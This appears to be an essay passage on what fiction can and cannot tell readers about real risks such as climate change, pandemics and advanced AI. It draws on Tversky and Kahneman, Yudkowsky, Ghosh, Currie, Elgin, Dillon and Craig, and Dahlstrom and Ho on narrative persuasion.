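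Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group of analysts can't have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one of the two statements and had nothing to contrast it with. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in a bet that didn't use the word "probable", which suggests that people aren't just taking the word to mean something like "plausible". The researchers offered people $25 if a chosen sequence of colours came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does.

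Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely, and novelists are good at supplying motives. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. They ranked "killed one of his employees" slightly higher when it was followed by "to prevent him from talking to the police".

These scenarios were a sentence or two long. It is a reasonable guess, not tested in these experiments, that a novel with 400 pages of causes and motives has a larger effect. People made the error much less often when the questions were about numbers of people instead of percentages. When students were asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher answer to the second question. Only 25% did when the questions were about how many of 100 men fit each description. A novelist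 could use this by having a character ask how many of 100 companies in the same position would get through each step without an accident.

Readers who have learned to multiply can also make the opposite mistake of treating 11% as the chance of any escape. It is the chance of this particular plot, and an AI system might escape in other ways. If a third of all the other possible histories also include an escape, the chance of an escape is 0.11 + 0.89 ÷ 3, or about 41%. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios make people underrate the chance of outcomes that can come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. So a reader can't correct for a story's persuasiveness by lowering her estimate by some standard amount, because the story may have led her to overestimate the chance of this escape and underestimate the chance of escapes in general.

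### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky made a broader complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time when he mentioned advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought they treated the films as historical cases, as if a nuclear war really had followed the invention of AI on some other planet, even though they didn't believe the films were prophecies.

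Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has such technology and isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the character nor the hardware existed. The novel was evidence only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, and his reasons might have had nothing to do with what he expected to happen.

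Fiction is poor evidence partly because authors have to entertain. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Authors also can't leave anything undecided, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

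The essay's most useful point is that starting a discussion from a story can leave most possibilities unconsidered. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions about the future of AI are open, such as whether it has a body and whether there is a war. There are 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked out one combination only because a film brought it to her attention. She may conclude that it is very unlikely and still never consider the other 1,023.

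Yudkowsky is right about the logic. His claim that films do great damage to people's judgement is weaker. His evidence is his own conversations, and few Americans in later surveys named the Terminator when they thought of AI. His argument also does not apply to every use of fiction. He later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which uses a fictional AI called Sable to illustrate an argument that the rest of the book makes without it.

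### Events that seem too strange

In *The Great Derangement* (2016), the novelist Amitav Ghosh argues that serious novels make some dangers too hard to believe in. The realist novel, he says, developed by describing everyday life and keeping extraordinary events out of sight, so a freak storm in one now looks contrived. In 1978, a tornado struck the part of Delhi where Ghosh, then a student, was walking. Tornadoes were almost unheard of there. He tried for years to put it into a novel but couldn't. He says that if he had read the scene in someone else's book, he would have thought the writer had run out of imagination.

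Stories can make unlikely events either too easy or too hard to believe, probably depending on whether the event has a cause in the story. The flood in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment followed an earthquake, while the Delhi tornado came without warning. Dahlstrom and Ho distinguish between external realism, which is accuracy about the actual world, and narrative realism, which is consistency with the rules of the story. Dragons don't exist, but one that breathes water still seems wrong because readers expect fire. One rule of realist novels is that the weather doesn't kill a main character without warning. A novelist who wants readers to accept a deadly storm therefore has to prepare them for it, which makes the storm look more predictable than real storms are.

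Climate change makes this convention more misleading. Suppose a storm that used to hit a town once in 500 years on average now hits it once in 50. The chance of at least one such storm during a 30-year mortgage rises from about 6% to 45%. A novelist who leaves the storm out because it would seem far-fetched is relying on an outdated idea of how often such storms happen.

Ghosh draws mostly on his own reading and writing, and his claim is about literary fiction. Science fiction has plenty of disasters, and he regards its exclusion from serious literature as part of the problem. He also acknowledges a few exceptions, including Barbara Kingsolver. Researchers could test his claim by presenting the same account of a freak storm to some people as a news report and to others as a novel chapter, then asking both groups how often such storms happen.

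### What the author looked up

Readers can easily spot some inventions. Dahlstrom and Ho imagine a story about making ethanol in which yeast waits for the right temperature before eating its lunch of sugar. Readers will know that yeast doesn't eat lunch, and the story can still get the temperature and ingredients right. Invented events can also be more accurate than real ones for some purposes. A true story about rising seas has to be about the present or the scientist who made the prediction, but an invented one can show a street as it would be at the predicted water level.

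Invented details are much harder to spot when they are plausible, and readers often pick up false facts from stories without noticing. Alex Luebke, for example, had to ask a glaciologist whether the pumping in Robinson's novel could work.

Footnotes can supply some of the evidence a story leaves out, but readers can't tell from them whether the novelist chose that evidence fairly. Michael Crichton's thriller *State of Fear* (2004), about environmentalists who stage natural disasters, presents the danger of global warming as greatly exaggerated. It has graphs, references to real scientific papers and an author's note saying that the footnotes are real. In 2005 a US Senate committee invited Crichton to testify. The novel cites a real paper by Peter Doran on Antarctic temperatures, but Doran later complained in the *New York Times* that Crichton had misused his research.

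Writers can't know which future will happen, however thorough their research. Weik von Mossner (2026) writes in *The Futures We Tell* that imagined futures are bound to be idiosyncratic and unstable, even when their authors start from peer-reviewed science.

Readers generally can't tell research from invention using a novel alone. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because most people can't check a scientific report themselves either. But they have some reason to trust the report because other scientists have looked for mistakes in it, while a novel's editor mostly looks for things other than scientific mistakes.

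### Whether readers gain knowledge

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can learn anything important from fiction. Jerome Stolnitz thought the truths in art were trivial. The lesson of *Pride and Prejudice*, he wrote, is that "stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart". In *Literature and Truth*, Vidmar quotes his verdict that artistic truths are "distinctly banal" and his complaint that they don't add up to a body of knowledge, since nobody minds if two novels contradict each other. She replies that he oversimplifies what makes art valuable for knowledge.

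Stolnitz's charge of banality doesn't fit the best climate fiction. Many readers of *The Ministry for the Future* probably hadn't known that humid heat can kill a healthy person sitting in the shade. Stolnitz could answer that physiologists discovered this and Robinson only passed it on. That is a good argument against the claim that novelists make discoveries, but they can inform the public by passing on what others have discovered.

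The philosopher Gregory Currie raises a more serious objection in *Book Symposium*, an introduction to his book *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He writes that people often exaggerate how much fiction can teach. According to Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's (2020) review of the book, Currie begins by pointing out a double standard. Critics who say that fiction harms people are expected to produce evidence, but admirers who say it educates them have made ambitious claims without facing the same demand.

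Currie also argues that fiction isn't a reliable source, because nobody tests a novel by experiment, argument or peer review. One reader might come to believe from a novel that humid heat is deadly, and another might come to believe from a different novel that exercise weakens the heart. Both have the same reason for their belief, and the first is right only because she happened to pick a novel that was accurate on that point.

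Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, replies that Currie misunderstands science, which aims at bold, imaginative discoveries and often overturns what people had thought secure. That is true, but scientists then test their ideas and give up many of them, while a wrong idea in a novel stays in print. So Currie's point about reliability still holds for facts that readers have to take on trust.

Even a very short fiction can give readers a good reason to change their minds if they can work out the conclusion for themselves. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy stones fell faster than light ones and someone tied one of each together. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true, so readers can see that the assumption is wrong without doing an experiment.

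The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks novels and thought experiments work in much the same way, through what she calls exemplification. A tailor's swatch exemplifies the colour and weave of a cloth, but not the size of the roll. An experiment similarly picks out some features of the world for people to examine, and Elgin says a novel can too. "Runaround" exemplifies a conflict between two pressures on a robot, and readers can check that this conflict would keep the robot circling.

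Binini, Huemer and Molinari note that another philosopher, Egan, reaches a sceptical conclusion because people use novels and thought experiments in different contexts. The contexts do differ, since a philosopher who publishes a thought experiment expects colleagues to attack it, whereas a reader who constantly argues with a thriller won't enjoy it much.

De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) argue in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* that novels have an advantage because they include details that philosophers leave out. One of their examples is an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in which robots keep finding the last human survivors every 33 minutes. The leaders suspect that the robots are tracking a ship with 1,345 passengers, and order its destruction. The pursuit ends and 47,973 people survive. Judged only by the number of lives, the order was justified if it had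 more than about a 3% chance of saving the fleet (1,345 ÷ 47,973).

Viewers see what it is like to give such an order, which a three-line thought experiment can't show them. But the writers decided that the gamble would succeed, and viewers may judge it by the result instead of the odds. De Smedt and De Cruz add in a footnote that the original script had the pilots see people aboard before they fired. The network objected, so the finished episode shows only ambiguous movement behind the portholes. What a broadcaster was willing to show therefore determined a detail that could easily change a viewer's moral judgement.

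The claims a reader can justifiably take from a story alone are usually conditional. For example, if a machine cares only about its task, it can do harm without hating anyone. If central banks pay owners to leave oil in the ground, the owners have a reason to exaggerate how much they would have pumped. Such claims are useful, and the first is enough to answer someone who thinks that only a malicious machine could be dangerous. But to choose a policy, a reader also needs to know whether the condition is true and how much harm or exaggeration to expect. The argument's conclusion therefore holds for choosing a policy, although a story can still justify some beliefs relevant to that choice.

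### Stories as models

Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature, and Claire Craig, a former director of the British Government Office for Science, want governments to make more use of stories as evidence. In *Storylistening* (2022), they call for experts to study existing stories and report what these contribute to a decision. Stories can offer new points of view on a problem, show how groups see themselves, serve as models of how something works, and help people anticipate what might happen. Dillon and Craig are not interested in telling stories to win people over, and they consider the evidence that reading creates useful empathy surprisingly weak.

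The film *Contagion* (2011) helped Matt Hancock, the British health secretary during the Covid-19 pandemic, recognise the importance of an early vaccine strategy. In the film, scientists develop a vaccine but there isn't enough of it, so officials draw birth dates by lottery to decide who gets it first. A minister who has seen this may ask about supplies sooner than one who hasn't, but can't learn from the film how many doses to order or from whom.

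Dillon and Craig point out that scientific models are also a kind of fiction, because they leave out most of the world. Jane Austen's novels explain the social rules of the English middle class but leave out war and colonialism, much as a map of the London Underground leaves out the streets. The comparison is fair, but scientists can also change a model and run it again, for example by raising the rainfall in a climate model by 10%. Robinson's novel *Aurora*, which Dillon and Craig read as a model of a society without waste, describes only one voyage of one starship, so it doesn't show what would happen under other conditions.

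They accept that not every story is a good guide. A story needs what they call metonymic legitimacy, which means that its particular details scale up to the general matter under discussion. But nobody can establish this from the story. To find out whether Britain would run short of vaccine, as the country in the film does, officials have to look at factories and contracts, and what they learn there justifies the decision. The film can prompt them to look, which may be valuable, especially if everyone else is attending to other problems. Tversky and Kahneman distrusted scenarios as a way to estimate probabilities, but they also thought them useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

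Storylistening therefore doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion. Dillon and Craig want stories considered together with other evidence, and their article on climate change, also called *Storylistening*, describes narrative models as filling gaps left by large computer models. The method also depends on experts. *Reading the Stars*, a report for people who plan British space policy, combines expert assessments with a workshop and analyses of stories. Someone reading a novel alone has none of this help. Dillon and Craig would like everyone to have enough "narrative literacy" to see a picture of the Terminator beside an article about AI and ask why it is there. They also warn that popular stories draw attention away from whatever they omit. The focus on humanlike robots, for example, distracts from AI systems spread across many computers.

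### Lowering the reader's resistance

*From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence* (Dillon, Craig and Tasker, 2026) distinguishes listening to stories to inform policy from telling them to persuade. Dahlstrom and Ho similarly distinguish helping people understand a dispute from persuading them to take a side. A writer who wants to persuade can choose events that favour one side, tell them through a character who comes to agree with it, and hide or undermine the other side's values. Dahlstrom and Ho ask whether it is ethical to use a technique that works only if it stays hidden.

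A writer may not have to hide the intention to persuade. In earlier research, stories lost much of their influence once people noticed that intention, but in a later experiment with four political issues, signalling it made no difference. If the later result is right, a novelist can print "I wrote this to win support for a carbon tax" on the first page without weakening the novel's influence. But if the earlier research is right, part of a story's influence depends on readers not knowing its purpose, and an honest writer should be uncomfortable with that.

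Disclosure doesn't remove the whole problem, because people sometimes have good reasons to resist. The accountant with two large cars objects to the carbon tax because it would cost him $200 a year. His objection isn't a mistake, so a story that stops him from thinking of it makes him understand the policy less well, at least while he is reading. There are answers to his objection, such as the harm his emissions do to other people, but he can weigh them only if he has the objection in mind.

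Dahlstrom and Ho think that persuasion is easier to justify when nearly everyone agrees on the goal, as when a tornado is approaching. They also mention vaccination as a case where the benefit to society might outweigh some loss of personal autonomy. By that standard, a story that persuades people to leave a burning valley is easier to justify than one that persuades them to favour a carbon tax over a ban on petrol cars. A story supporting a law to halt the development of more powerful AI is harder to judge, because nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe but experts disagree about how likely one is. A story that made the danger feel certain would hide that disagreement.

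Who is telling the story matters too. People expect press officers to promote their employers but scientists to be objective, so a scientist who uses a story to persuade may be exploiting that trust. But scientists who refuse to tell stories leave storytelling to people without such scruples. Dahlstrom and Ho cite a 2008 speech in which the radio journalist Robert Krulwich criticised scientists for not answering the stories of creationism with stories of their own. They also discuss the belief that vaccines cause autism. Studies have repeatedly found no link, but many parents have been more convinced by accounts of children who developed autism just after a vaccination.

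Many of those accounts are probably true but incomplete. Suppose a million children are vaccinated at some point in their second year, and parents notice the first signs of autism in 1% of them during that year, at times unrelated to the vaccination. By coincidence, roughly 800 families will notice the signs within a month after the vaccination. A scientist could reply with a story about an unvaccinated child who catches polio. Dahlstrom and Ho note that such a story can be accurate in every detail and still describe a worst case that is unlikely to happen to any particular child. The scientist could also write about a researcher who counts autism cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated children and has to explain the result to one of the 800 families. Readers could then see why the family's experience is real but isn't evidence against the vaccine.
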